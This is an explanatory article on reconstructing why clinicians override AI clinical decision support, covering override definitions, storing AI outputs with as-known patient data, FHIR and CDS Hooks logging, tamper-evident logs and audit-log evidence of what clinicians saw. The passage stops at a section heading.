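# Reconstructing the circumstances in which a clinician overrode an AI recommendation

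## What an override is and why its circumstances matter later

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician warnings, scores or recommendations about a particular patient. Early systems, in the 1980s and 1990s, used if-then rules from human experts. Many newer ones are machine-learning models trained on past records or images. With either kind, the clinician can usually override the advice by doing something other than what the software proposed. Most overrides go unnoticed, but some draw attention because a patient dies or sues, or because a hospital finds that its doctors reject one model's advice nearly every time. Someone then has to work out what advice reached the clinician, what the screen showed and why the clinician chose as they did, and the patient's chart often doesn't contain enough information to establish any of this.

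### The forms that AI advice takes

The *Clinical Decision Support* page from ONC, the US health IT office, covers order sets, documentation templates and reference material as well as alerts. An override requires output about one patient that a clinician could act on or refuse. For certifying electronic health records, ONC also separates rule-based tools from "predictive" ones, which its *Decision support interventions* describes as using "algorithms or models that derive relationships from training data". According to ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), since January 2025 the certification rules have also provided for clinicians to send feedback on alerts, which could also record the reason for an override.

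*Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025), a British white paper based on simulated consultations, describes a range of AI tools. Some only present information, some produce risk scores that the clinician must interpret, and others directly recommend treatment.

An interruptive alert halts the clinician's work until they respond. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied the best-documented recent example, a fixed-rule alert for primary care patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. It appeared when the doctor opened the chart and offered ready-made orders for a blood-pressure drug, a blood test and an electronic consultation with a kidney specialist. It stayed until the doctor accepted it, deferred it or gave a reason for overriding it. A passive alert requires no response. Park, Chae and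 colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, examined one in a Seoul emergency department that displayed a line of warning text before the doctor confirmed an order but did not block the order.

A score in a list, such as a ranking of a ward's patients by their risk of sepsis, interrupts the clinician even less. A score of 0.8 becomes a recommendation only when a protocol or threshold ties an action to it. Without such a rule, a clinician who takes no action on a high-scoring patient has not rejected a recommendation, though a lawyer may later argue otherwise. Software can also mark an image, for instance by highlighting a suspicious area on a chest X-ray. The clinician can depart from its output by dismissing the mark or by reporting a lesion where the software marked nothing.

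Drafted orders are more detailed. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Decision2Care, an experimental system for emergency and intensive care that selects a drug regimen with its dose, route and frequency, so a clinician could keep the drug and change the dose. A chatbot's answer is the hardest form to define precisely, because it may run to several paragraphs and offer more than one option, each with a hedge. Bao and colleagues also warn that a language model's explanation may leave out the findings that led to its decision.

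### Override and its neighbours

An override is a clinician's decision to reject or change an AI system's recommendation after it has reached them. A computer log is weak evidence that the recommendation reached the clinician first, or that the clinician made a decision about it.

Modifying a recommendation is therefore an override, though a record should distinguish it from outright refusal. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists three responses to AI advice (accept, modify, reject) and describes modification as the most valuable, because it shows what the clinician preferred instead. In *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025), a simulation of psychologists reviewing AI estimates of depression and trauma, the simulated clinician can raise the severity for safety or lower it to avoid a false positive. Overestimating and underestimating severity harm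 patients differently, so a reviewer will also want to know which way the clinician changed the estimate.

Deferring an alert postpones the decision. Doctors in the kidney-disease study overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts (59.6%) and deferred another 182 (14.6%) by choosing "remind me next visit". In 18 of those deferrals, they chose it more than once. Samal and colleagues suggest that the doctors valued the advice but lacked the time, or that they had found a way to avoid the alert, since deferring required no justification. A single deferral is not an override, but a doctor who defers the same alert at four consecutive visits has in effect rejected it, and a reviewer would do better to treat the series as one decision.

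Not using the tool at all is also different from overriding it, and European law distinguishes the two. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the AI Act's rule on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to decide "not to use" it "or to otherwise disregard, override or reverse" its output.

Clinicians may never have seen the recommendation they appear to have followed or overridden. In the randomised trial of the kidney-disease alert, the software also generated alerts in the comparison arm but didn't show them to the doctors. Orders matching the advice followed in 34.6% of those cases, against 49.9% where doctors could see the alert. Much apparent compliance is therefore coincidence, because the doctors chose the same action for their own reasons. Anyone who only matched alerts against orders would also count the remaining 65% of cases in the comparison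 arm as overrides, although those doctors never received the advice.

Cases where the advice was displayed and the doctor did nothing are harder to classify. A doctor who reads a passive warning, weighs it and carries on has overridden it, but leaves the same trace as a doctor who never noticed it and so did not override it. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* avoids this problem by counting only whether an alert triggered an action, such as placing an order, and grouping acknowledgement, deferral and dismissal together as no response. That is reasonable for measuring uptake, but it doesn't help in judging an individual doctor.

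The counting rule can greatly change the measured override rate. At the Seoul hospital, an earlier study based on log data had put the rate at 61.9%. Park and colleagues read the charts, counted an alert as overridden if the same prescription reappeared within 48 hours, and got 92.9%. The two rates are not directly comparable, because Park and colleagues had picked alerts that doctors often overrode and the hospital had changed its drug database between the studies. Within their own sample, however, the log had classed 200 of 382 alerts as overridden and 182 as not, while the final count of overrides was 355. At least 155 of the 182 alerts that doctors had apparently heeded must therefore have changed category. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies from the older literature on drug alerts and found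 average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%.

### Hard cases

Suppose a junior doctor opens the chart and dismisses the warning without telling anyone, and the consultant later prescribes the drug. The log records an override, but the consultant did not make one, because they never received the recommendation. If the junior had authority over the prescription, the override is the junior's. If the junior had instead mentioned the warning on the ward round, the consultant would have received it, but no system would have recorded that. Some of the comments that doctors typed into the kidney-disease alert disclaimed the decision, such as "Not PCP" (not the patient's primary care physician) or "labile BP, managed by specialists". A reconstruction therefore has to establish who dismissed the alert and what part that person had in the decision.

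Overrides are harder to judge when the clinician had made up their mind before the AI answered. A useful test is whether the decision could still change when the advice arrived. A surgeon who reads a risk score after the operation has not overridden it. But a radiologist who forms an opinion, sees the software's contrary mark and signs the original report anyway has overridden the software, because the report could still have changed. This is true even if all the radiologist's reasons predate the mark. Logs can again be misleading here. Doctors overrode the kidney-disease alert with the comments "already discussed" and "done", which Samal and colleagues classed as agreement.

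When a doctor follows only part of a recommendation, a reviewer needs to consider each part separately. The alert bundled a drug, a blood test and a specialist consultation, so a doctor who signed only the blood test overrode the rest. Even a response recorded as an override can be consistent with the recommendation. One doctor overrode the alert with the explanation that the patient had a history of raised potassium, "so will start w/ 5 mg and monitor carefully". The alert proposed 5 mg of lisinopril for patients not yet on that type of drug, so this doctor may have been following it. It is just as easy to mistake an override for acceptance. Clicking "accept" only put the orders in a basket, and doctors went on to sign about a third of them. A reviewer who checks only the click will therefore count the unsigned orders as advice followed.

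### The five elements of the decision context

The decision context is the set of facts that held when the clinician decided. It has five elements.

- The AI's output: the recommendation itself, as the software produced it for that patient from the data it then held.
- The display: what actually appeared in front of the clinician. Software can compute a warning that sits behind a tab nobody opened.
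- The displayed confidence: the number, label or colour by which the system told the clinician how sure it was. Rejecting a tentative suggestion needs less justification than rejecting a near-certain one, provided the certainty was deserved.
- The ability to intervene: whether the clinician had the time, the authority and the working controls to do otherwise.
- The factors behind the choice: what the clinician knew, believed, feared or had no time for.

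In an example adapted from Singh and colleagues, an AI tool recommends starting an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that reduces hospital admissions in heart failure. An experienced internist declines because the patient's potassium is 5.6, above the normal range. A nurse practitioner two years out of training declines because he has never started the drug on his own, and refers the patient to cardiology. High potassium is a more usual objection to lisinopril than to this drug, but the contrast works with either. If the internist also refers the patient, both charts will contain a recommendation, no prescription and a cardiology referral. The recorded reason may not distinguish the two cases either. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, which covers two Saudi hospitals, 37.7% of overridden drug alerts had no recorded reason and another 43.3%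 had only "physician approved override".

A reviewer who learns the rest will probably approve of the internist and fault the nurse practitioner for delaying a treatment that was suitable for the patient. But a few more facts could reverse both judgments. The internist was careless if the potassium result was a month old and a normal value from that morning was next to it on the screen, and the nurse practitioner's referral was prudent if she or he had no senior colleague to ask and cardiology could see the patient within days.

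### Who reads a reconstruction

A reconstruction is an account of the decision context, assembled afterwards from records, system data and testimony. Its readers want different things from it.

According to Bao and colleagues, peer reviewers at morbidity and mortality conferences, where clinicians go over cases that went badly, ask what was known at each step and why somebody did or did not order a test. To answer these questions, reviewers need the as-known state, meaning the patient data as the system held them at the time, without later results or corrections.

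England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) argues in *Building a safer future for patients* that investigators cannot understand the risks of AI by examining algorithms alone and must also study how hospitals buy, install and monitor the technology and how clinicians interact with it. Investigators therefore look beyond the individual clinician and treat one override mainly as a sample of how the system works, asking whether other staff closed the same alert or whether the display had changed that month. HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026) also mentions a new investigation of AI scribes, which, as HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* explains, listen to consultations and generate the documentation. They matter to anyone reconstructing an override because the note that explains it may itself be AI output.

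A court has to compare the clinician with the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent clinician would have done in the same circumstances. To study this legal exposure, Lawton and colleagues gave transcripts of their simulated consultations to other clinicians and asked whether the decisions were appropriate. They fear that clinicians will become "liability sinks", absorbing blame that belongs partly to people whose earlier decisions shaped the system. A clinician defending against such blame needs the reconstruction to cover what the developer and the hospital did, as well as the clinician's own conduct. In Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News*, Flynn, who advises US health systems on litigation, asks whether any given AI output materially informed or documented the clinical decision. A recommendation that the clinician considered and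 rejected would seem to meet that test as clearly as one they followed.

Regulators care about the product. Under the European Commission's text of the AI Act, the question would be whether the design let the clinician understand the output and set it aside. In the United States, the design also helps determine whether the software is legally a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which decision support functions fall outside that definition. One of the criteria, set out in Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, is that the software is meant to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations. An override in which the clinician could not find that basis is evidence about the software. In Britain, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations in September,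 and the government has yet to respond. Minutes from an earlier meeting of the commission, also known as the National AI Commission, show that its agenda included clinician liability, feedback loops and hospitals' capacity to monitor products after sale.

Developers read overrides to improve the model. Singh and colleagues, who work for a company called Altitude and have yet to report a validation of their framework, propose to store each interaction as

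(*s*, *r*, *δ*, *a*, *k*, *c*, *o*)

that is, the patient's state, the recommendation, the clinician's response, the action actually taken, the clinician's identity, the payment contract and the patient's later outcome. The action taken is indispensable for this purpose, since a bare "rejected" teaches a model nothing about what to recommend instead. As evidence for any of the other readers the record is thin. It has no field for what the screen displayed, how sure the system claimed to be or whether the clinician was free to act, and the clinician's reason is something the developer would have to infer from patterns across many overrides. It does hold the outcome, which the clinician could not have known.

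## What the AI recommended

To judge an override, a reviewer first needs the exact recommendation the software made, so the hospital or the developer has to store the output as soon as the software produces it. Running the software again later on the same patient is not a safe substitute, because the software, its settings and the patient's data may all have changed since the clinician decided, and the new output won't show whether they have.

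Older rule-based systems are a partial exception. Alu and Oluwadare (2026), in *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, point out that these systems were deterministic, so a reviewer could retrace the path from input to advice. Re-running such a tool reproduces the original advice if the hospital still has the old version, settings and data, but a hospital that kept all of those would probably have kept the output as well.

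### What changes before a re-run

Developers replace their models, and a model that runs on a vendor's servers can change without the hospital installing anything. Average accuracy is a poor guide to how such a change affects one patient. Decision2Care, the experimental emergency-care system, has a decision model that returns probabilities and a controller that applies fixed rules to them. When Bao and colleagues replaced the decision model and kept the controller, accuracy across 546 emergency admissions rose only from 86.5% to 87.2%, but in patients with an inflamed gallbladder it rose from 77.7% to 87.8%. An investigator who re-ran a gallbladder case on the second model could easily get a correct diagnosis where the first model had given the clinician a wrong one.

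The alert threshold may also have changed. Decision2Care orders a test when its probability reaches 0.5. If the threshold were 0.6, a probability of 0.52 would produce no order, even with the same model. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm for screening colon biopsies whose threshold is set at deployment, so two hospitals with the same software could get different alerts for the same slide. Other local settings include the list of drugs that the pharmacy stocks and the drug database behind the alerts. The Seoul hospital described earlier changed its drug database between two studies of its override rate.

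Patient data keep changing after the event because results arrive late, laboratories correct them and doctors finish their notes at the end of a shift. This affected Bao and colleagues' experiment, which used old hospital records. In 164 of the 546 admissions, the "presenting history" that Decision2Care received contained information about the patient's course in the emergency department, which a tool running when the patient arrived would not have had.

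Some language-model tools search a library of guidelines and papers and base their answers on what they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. When someone updates the library, the same model can give different advice. Alu and Oluwadare propose logging every change to the library, so an auditor can see which version of a guideline the tool could have cited on a given day.

The prompt contains the developer's standing instructions as well as the clinician's question, and the developer can edit those instructions without changing the model's version number. Bao and colleagues tried 14 variants in which they reworded the questions, reordered the options or reformatted the patient's record. Accuracy changed by between −2.1 and +1.3 percentage points. The average change is small, but the diagnosis for the patient under review may be one of those that changed.

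Finally, language models usually choose each next word at random, weighted by its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Bao and colleagues ran every system five times for this reason. The language-model agent they used for comparison, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, correctly diagnosed between seven and nine of the same nine meningitis patients, depending on the run. Decision2Care doesn't write text, but its answers to repeated requests also varied.

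If a re-run contradicts the clinician's account, the reviewer cannot tell which of these changes caused the difference, or whether the clinician misremembers. A match is better evidence, though not proof, because a tool that gives the same advice in eight runs out of ten may have given different advice when the clinician used it.

### The as-known state

A hospital can often undo the changes to the patient's data, because each item is stored with both the time it was true of the patient and the time the system received it. A blood result is true as of the moment the nurse drew the blood, and it reaches the record perhaps an hour later. A corrected result has the same draw time as the original but a later time of receipt.

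Take an invented case. A 70-year-old man weighing 72 kg needs an antibiotic that the kidneys remove from the body. A nurse draws blood at 07:30, and at 08:15 the system receives a creatinine of 1.1 mg/dL. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. At 09:00 a dosing tool reads this value and estimates how fast the kidneys clear it, using a standard formula for men:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine) = (70 × 72) / (72 × 1.1) = 63.6 mL/min

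The tool recommends a dose every 24 hours, which is its rule for a clearance of 50 or more. Below 50, the rule is a dose every 48 hours. The doctor has noticed that the patient passed very little urine overnight. At 09:10 she overrides the tool and orders a dose every 48 hours. At 10:30 the laboratory finds an error and corrects the creatinine to 1.9. Someone re-runs the tool at noon and gets a clearance of 36.8, and the tool now recommends a dose every 48 hours.

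A reviewer who relied on the noon run would conclude that the doctor had followed the advice and would miss the override. If the doctor had accepted the 24-hour dose, the reviewer would accuse her of ignoring a warning that the tool could not have given before 10:30.

The database should hold two rows for this one blood sample:

| Creatinine (mg/dL) | True at | Received at |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 07:30 | 08:15 |
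| 1.9 | 07:30 | 10:30 |

To recover the as-known state at a time *t*, a query does the following:

1. Discard every row that the system received after *t*.
2. For each test, keep the rows with the latest "true at" time.
3. If more than one row remains, take the one that the system received last.

With *t* at 09:00 the query returns 1.1, and with *t* at noon it returns 1.9. Filtering on the time of the blood draw instead is an easy mistake. The nurse drew the blood at 07:30, so both rows pass that filter, and a query that then picks the most recent version returns 1.9 even for 09:00, when nobody had that number yet.

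The method fails if the system overwrites the old value when a correction arrives, because a query can no longer find it. It can also fail if the reviewer uses the wrong system's clock. The laboratory may issue the correction at 10:30, but if the dosing tool works from a copy of the record that refreshes on the hour, it would still read 1.1 at 10:45. HL7's *CDS Hooks*, a specification that lets an electronic health record call outside decision-support software, lists advice based on outdated patient data as a safety risk.

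Even a perfect reconstruction of the record as it was known at the time shows only what the tool could have read. When Bao and colleagues had Decision2Care predict deaths in 72 patients, the tool chose which records to open and read a median of 54% of those available. The inputs the software used therefore need to be stored with its recommendation. The as-known query is a fallback for when nobody saved them.

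### What to store, and where the standards put it

HL7 develops the main standards for exchanging health data. The most important today, FHIR, divides a record into small units called resources, such as a laboratory result or a prescription. A Provenance resource describes how a piece of data came about, including who or what produced it and from which inputs. An AuditEvent resource logs an action, such as a user opening a chart, so it belongs mainly with the audit logs in the next section. CDS Hooks is the standard for live exchanges in which a decision-support service returns its advice to the health record as "cards".

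The table shows the fields that a stored recommendation needs, filled in for the dosing example.

| Field | Dosing example | Where it can go |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier of this recommendation | A unique code | CDS Hooks card identifier |
| Patient and user | The patient; the doctor | CDS Hooks request |
| Time produced | 09:00 | FHIR Provenance |
| Software and version | Dosing tool, version 4.2 | FHIR Device, linked from Provenance |
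| Threshold and local settings | 48-hour interval below 50 mL/min | General settings field of FHIR Device |
| Inputs, each with both times | Creatinine 1.1, true at 07:30, received 08:15; age; weight | CDS Hooks request; links from Provenance |
| Prompt and retrieved documents | None, since the tool uses no language model | Documents linked from Provenance |
| Raw score or probabilities | Clearance 63.6 mL/min | Partly, in a draft FHIR extension for certainty |
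| Full advice | One dose every 24 hours | CDS Hooks card |
| Response and its time | Overridden, 09:10 | CDS Hooks feedback |

If the Provenance resource lists the creatinine result as an input but the link doesn't name a version, a reviewer who follows it after 10:30 will find 1.9. FHIR allows a link to a specific version, but this only helps if the server keeps old versions, which FHIR does not require.

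HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, the part of FHIR written specifically for AI, is still a working draft of version 1.0.0. It is a guide to marking data that an AI system produced or altered. Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026), a software vendor's notes on its weekly meetings, reports that the project was still resolving ballot comments in August. The draft requires a label on every resource that AI has influenced, but the label does not identify the model or show whether a clinician reviewed the output. Those details go into a Provenance resource, which is optional, and HL7 warns that a missing Provenance resource is not evidence that AI was uninvolved. The change log shows that HL7 made the label compulsory and added the extension for certainty only after the ballot version.

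The guide is also likely to work better for documenting accepted advice than rejected advice. When a doctor accepts a drafted order, the resulting prescription is labeled as a resource that AI produced. If she dismisses the card and writes her own prescription, the record may not keep anything the AI produced, so a hospital that wants evidence about overrides has to save the rejected card deliberately.

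CDS Hooks comes closer to capturing an override because it covers the exchange between the health record and the service. When a clinician opens a chart or signs an order, the health record sends the service a request. The request includes a unique code for that call, identifies the patient and user, and may contain some clinical data. If the data are incomplete, the service can fetch more from the record with a temporary access token. The saved request may then contain only some of the inputs, so the service has to log whatever else it fetched. After the clinician responds, the health record can send feedback giving the card's identifier, the outcome, the time and an optional reason.

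The specification leaves several gaps in this trail. Services do not have to accept feedback. The card's identifier is optional, and without it the health record sends no feedback about the card. If the clinician ignores a card, the health record sends the service nothing. The only permitted outcomes are "accepted" and "overridden", so if a clinician accepts a suggested order and then halves the dose, the feedback will probably record the order as accepted. The card also has no standard field for the model's version.

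Version 2.0.1 is the current published release. The HL7 change log lists feedback and override reasons as additions in version 2.0 and shows version 3.0 at the ballot stage. The version 3.0 draft leaves the most basic gap, because HL7's *StructureDefinition CDSHooksResponse* still makes the card identifier optional. HL7's *StructureDefinition CRDHooksResponse*, a stricter variant for checking what a patient's insurance covers, requires the identifier. A hospital could write the same requirement into its contract with a decision-support vendor.

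Imaging has its own standard, DICOM, which lets software save findings as a structured report with fields for the algorithm's name, version and parameters. IHE, an initiative that publishes detailed instructions for using such standards together, has a profile called AI Results for storing and displaying the output of imaging AI. Some products save only a picture with marks drawn on it, which preserves the appearance of the finding but not the score behind it. Scans on which the software marked nothing cause the most trouble. If a radiologist reports a lesion on one, a reviewer needs to know whether the software found nothing or never ran, and only an explicitly stored negative result can settle this.

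### Recording each step and protecting the log

A log can also cover how the software arrived at its advice. At each step, Decision2Care records the controller's question to the model, the patient information available, the probability of every option and the rule that turned those probabilities into an action. In one of Bao and colleagues' cases, a patient with appendicitis had a recorded allergy to cefaclor, an antibiotic. The system first chose metronidazole with ceftriaxone, but its allergy check flagged the ceftriaxone. It then tried cefazolin, which the check also flagged, and settled on metronidazole with ciprofloxacin. If a doctor then changed the order back to ceftriaxone, a record of the final order alone would show only that one antibiotic had replaced another. The full log would show that the system had already rejected ceftriaxone because of an allergy, though not necessarily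 whether the doctor could see that.

The log helped trace errors. In four admissions the system was confident but wrong. Each time, its confidence had jumped from between 0.23 and 0.47 to between 0.72 and 0.85 after it processed a single imaging report. One ultrasound report described findings "compatible with acute cholecystitis", and the system adopted that as the diagnosis, although the patient's recorded diagnosis was pancreatitis. A clinician who overrode that recommendation because the other evidence suggested pancreatitis could cite the log in support.

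All of this testing used old records. Bao and colleagues leave to future studies how clinicians would use such a log and how much reviewing a case would cost. They accessed the main decision model through a vendor account with no data retention, so a hospital with the same arrangement could not get a copy from the vendor if its own log failed.

A log is weaker evidence if someone could have edited it after the patient came to harm. Alu and Oluwadare propose a tamper-evident log, which reveals edits without necessarily preventing them. The usual technique relies on a hash, a short code that a program computes from a piece of data and that changes completely if anyone alters the data. Each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

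*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ)

Here *r*ₙ is the new log entry, *h*ₙ₋₁ is the previous hash and H is the hash function. If someone later changes the 09:00 creatinine from 1.1 to 1.9, the hash of that entry no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. A person who controls the whole log could recompute the chain, so the hospital should regularly give the latest hash to an outsider for safekeeping. Some designs use a blockchain, a ledger that many parties share. Alu and Oluwadare consider public blockchains too slow for clinical work and prefer ledgers restricted to approved participants.

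Hashing is a mature technique in other fields, but Alu and Oluwadare describe their clinical design as conceptual and report no prototype. Even a working version would not guarantee that the entries were true. If the software logged the wrong input at 09:00, the hashes would protect that incorrect entry. They also can't reveal a recommendation that the software never logged.

### Explanations produced afterwards

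When the record of the output is thin, a reviewer may try to use the software to find out what led to the recommendation. Most methods for this are post hoc, meaning that they analyse a prediction after the model has made it. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, gives the example of a radiologist who receives an 87% probability of cancer for a lung nodule, together with a heat map of the regions that weighed most in the result. The map does not show what the model detected in those regions. Similarly, rankings of the most influential variables do not show how the variables interacted. Ankolekar adds that post hoc methods can produce plausible explanations that misdescribe the model's internal logic, and Lu and colleagues give the same warning about AI in pathology.

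If an investigator asks a chatbot on Tuesday why it recommended a drug on Monday, it generates new text from whatever the investigator has given it, without access to Monday's computation. If the chatbot also gave the clinician an explanation on Monday, the hospital should store it with the rest of the output. That explanation is good evidence of what the software showed the clinician, even if it is poor evidence of what produced the recommendation.

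Removing an input and running the model again is a more reliable test. Bao and colleagues removed the results for lipase and amylase, two pancreatic enzymes, from the records of 37 patients with pancreatitis. Diagnostic accuracy fell by 54.1 percentage points, while removing any other source of information left it unchanged. They also reran the four cases the system had confidently misdiagnosed, this time without the misleading imaging report, and it got three of them right. In the fourth, they added the patient's lipase result instead. The diagnosis was still wrong, but confidence fell to 0.62, below the 0.70 threshold, so the system would have sent the case to a clinician.

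These experiments are still re-runs, and they require the same model and the saved patient information. The same is true of some of the study's most persuasive figures. In one patient, the probability of a blood clot in the lungs rose from 0.45 to 0.96 after a chest scan. Bao and colleagues obtained these two numbers after the run by putting an extra question to the model at each saved step. Decision2Care did not use them to choose its actions. Bao and colleagues note that the system is fast enough to do this during the work-up. A hospital that wants to rely on such numbers when judging an override should have the system produce them then and store them with the recommendation.

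## What the clinician was shown and looked at

If a hospital has stored its AI output well, a reviewer can establish what the software recommended, but whether the clinician saw the recommendation is a separate question that is easy to overlook. A reviewer who finds a warning in the system and a decision that went against it may conclude too quickly that the clinician ignored the warning.

### Four states

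It helps to ask which of four states the output had reached when the clinician decided.

- Existed: the software had produced the output and some system held it.
- Displayed: the output, or a sign of it such as an icon or a subject line, was on a screen in front of the clinician.
- Opened: the clinician did something to bring up the full content, such as clicking the icon.
- Attended to: the clinician looked at the content and took it in.

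The intensive care unit at the University Hospital of Bern uses BEACON, a model that warns of failing circulation or breathing, but doctors don't receive all of its alarms. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) found that 16.5% of the alarms came within an hour of admission, when doctors are already busy with the patient. The team then stopped notifying physicians of alarms from that first hour. The model still generates them, so a reviewer who searched only its output would find warnings that doctors were never sent.

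Clinicians may be shown an alert without opening it in AI Consult, a language-model tool that checks clinicians' notes at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool's traffic-light design. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell means moderate concerns, which clinicians can choose whether to view. A red alert is a pop-up that they must view and acknowledge before they can continue. A reviewer can fairly ask why a clinician didn't open a yellow alert, but choosing not to look at the advice is not the same as overriding it.

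A click acknowledging a red alert is good evidence that the alert was on the screen, but poor evidence that the clinician read it. During testing, acknowledging one red alert made the software check the clinician's unfinished notes, which could set off another. A clinician in this loop would have left a string of acknowledgements in the log and may well have stopped reading the alerts after the second. Penda's engineers changed the trigger to prevent the loop.

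Some AI output appears without the clinician opening it separately. *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* describes a pilot at NYU Langone Health in which GPT-4 summaries of a patient's earlier notes appeared when the clinician opened the chart before a visit. A log entry for opening the chart is therefore evidence that the summary was displayed, but not that the clinician read it, because they may have opened the chart only to look up a phone number.

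### What an audit log can establish

The usual evidence on these questions is the audit log. US security rules have required health organisations to record activity in their systems since 2005. Nearly every American health record system now logs who accessed which patient's record, when, and what they did in it. The lines below come from a sample log in *Using electronic health record audit logs to study clinical activity* by Rule, Chiang and Hribar (2020).

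| Time | User | Record | Action | Computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13:04:52 | DOEJOHN | 105837489 | View Problem List | MED1238 |
| 13:05:02 | DOEJOHN | 105837489 | View Note | MED1238 |
| 13:05:04 | DOEJOHN | 105837489 | View Note | MED1238 |
| 13:05:32 | SMITHJANE | 107483726 | View Patient Summary | MED2938 |
| 13:13:32 | SMITHJANE | 107483726 | View Patient Summary | MED2938 |

John Doe viewed a note at 13:05:02 and viewed a note again two seconds later. The log doesn't record which note, so he may have opened two notes or the same one twice. Jane Smith opened a patient summary, and her next entry is exactly eight minutes later. She may have been reading during that time or away from the screen. If the summary page included an AI warning, these entries would not show it.

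An audit log is therefore most useful for showing that a clinician opened something, provided that the AI output has its own page, message or button. It is less useful for showing what was displayed, because it usually names the screen without listing what was on it, and it doesn't record what the clinician paid attention to. A log can show when a clinician opened an important note, though *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* goes further and suggests that it can settle whether the clinician saw the note immediately or hours after a colleague wrote it.

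Logs also differ between products. *EHR audit logs* (Adler-Milstein, Adelman and colleagues, 2020) reports that the standards for them are narrow. Some logs capture detailed mouse movements, but most save storage by recording only events tied to a particular screen or document, without the underlying clicks. A reviewer needs to know which kind the hospital has before drawing conclusions from a missing entry.

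Noori and colleagues point out that ordinary audit logs don't capture the use of AI models. They propose MedLog, which creates a separate record each time a person or system calls a model. Each record has nine fields: header, model, user, target, inputs, internal artifacts, outputs, outcomes and feedback. Four pilots in Switzerland, Vietnam and the United States have produced more than three million records. The outputs field holds what the developer intended a human to see, so a MedLog record alone proves that the output existed but not that it reached a screen. A hospital can learn more by linking the record to the audit log, and the protocol allows for this because the outcomes field can include what users did in the health record after viewing the output. The link is harder to make on a hospital ward, where a team shares the work and the person who triggered the model may not be the person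 who made the decision.

Some logs that do cover AI are too coarse for judging a single decision. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System*, an audit of nurses in Romania, used network logs to detect nurses who had sent patient data to unapproved AI tools. The auditors could not tie those logs to individual interactions, so if they detected one transfer, they marked all ten of that nurse's audited interactions as breaches of procedure. This is defensible in a hospital-wide audit, but it would be unfair to a nurse whose handling of one alert was in dispute.

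### What happened to 799 alerts

Older work on conventional alerts illustrates how much researchers can, with effort, learn from an audit log. Amroze, Field and colleagues (2019), in *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, traced 799 alerts about older patients who had just left hospital, usually with new or high-risk medicines. A medical group in Massachusetts had sent the alerts to the inboxes of 75 primary care physicians in 2010 and 2011 as part of a trial, and they stayed there until somebody opened them. Of the alerts, 593 only gave information, 169 recommended a test and 37 recommended a change of medication. The trial had found that the alerts neither increased outpatient visits nor reduced readmissions, and the researchers wanted to know what the physicians had done with them.

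Somebody opened every alert, but the addressee opened only 627 (78.5%). Staff or another clinician opened the other 172. The addressee may still have heard about those. After 100 of the 172, the addressee did something in the patient's record by the end of the next day, perhaps because a nurse had passed the message on or for an unrelated reason.

The researchers could follow the doctor's next step in the log for 616 of the 627 alerts. The doctor went straight to viewing the patient's record after 208 of them (33.8%). This happened after 28.1% of the alerts that only gave information, 47.1% of those that recommended a test and 54.8% of those that recommended a medication change. In the other 408 cases the doctor moved on to a different patient or did nothing in the system for five minutes.

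When doctors went on to open the patient's record, they spent an average of 106 seconds (median 64) on the alert and the record together. Otherwise, the alert stayed on the screen for an average of 26 seconds (median 15). Fifteen seconds is enough to read a short warning and decide that it needs no action, especially for a doctor who knows the patient. The log entries would be identical if the doctor had cleared the message from the inbox without taking it in.

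A longer window includes doctors who glanced at an alert between appointments and dealt with it later. By the end of the day after opening an alert, the recipient had done something in the patient's record in 538 of 799 cases (67.3%), though this includes merely viewing it. Only 18 of the 37 medication recommendations were followed by any sign of the doctor viewing the medication list or ordering a drug, and the recommendation may not have been the reason. A longer window also includes more actions that the doctor would have taken anyway, like the matching orders that followed hidden alerts in the kidney-disease trial.

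The team wanted to know how full each inbox was when the alert arrived, but the log had no snapshots of the inboxes, and anyone reconstructing a single case is likely to have the same problem. They therefore collected every message the doctor had received over the preceding year, removed those the doctor had completed or postponed before the alert's delivery date, and counted the rest. They counted a message as unopened if the log had no record of it being opened by that date. The method resembles the as-known query for patient data, and it works only if the system has kept the times at which messages arrived and left. It showed that 199 of the alerts had landed in inboxes with more than 157 other notifications. A doctor with that many notifications has a better excuse for missing an alert, but the patient's chart would not show how full the inbox was.

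The other obstacle was that nobody had documented what the log's codes meant. The researchers created simulated patients, triggered alerts for them and had a physician open the alerts and click through the charts. A data manager then looked up the same moments in the log to find the code each action produced. An investigator could do this for a disputed override, but would need a test system running the software version the clinician used, since an update may have changed the codes or the screens.

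### How far to trust a duration

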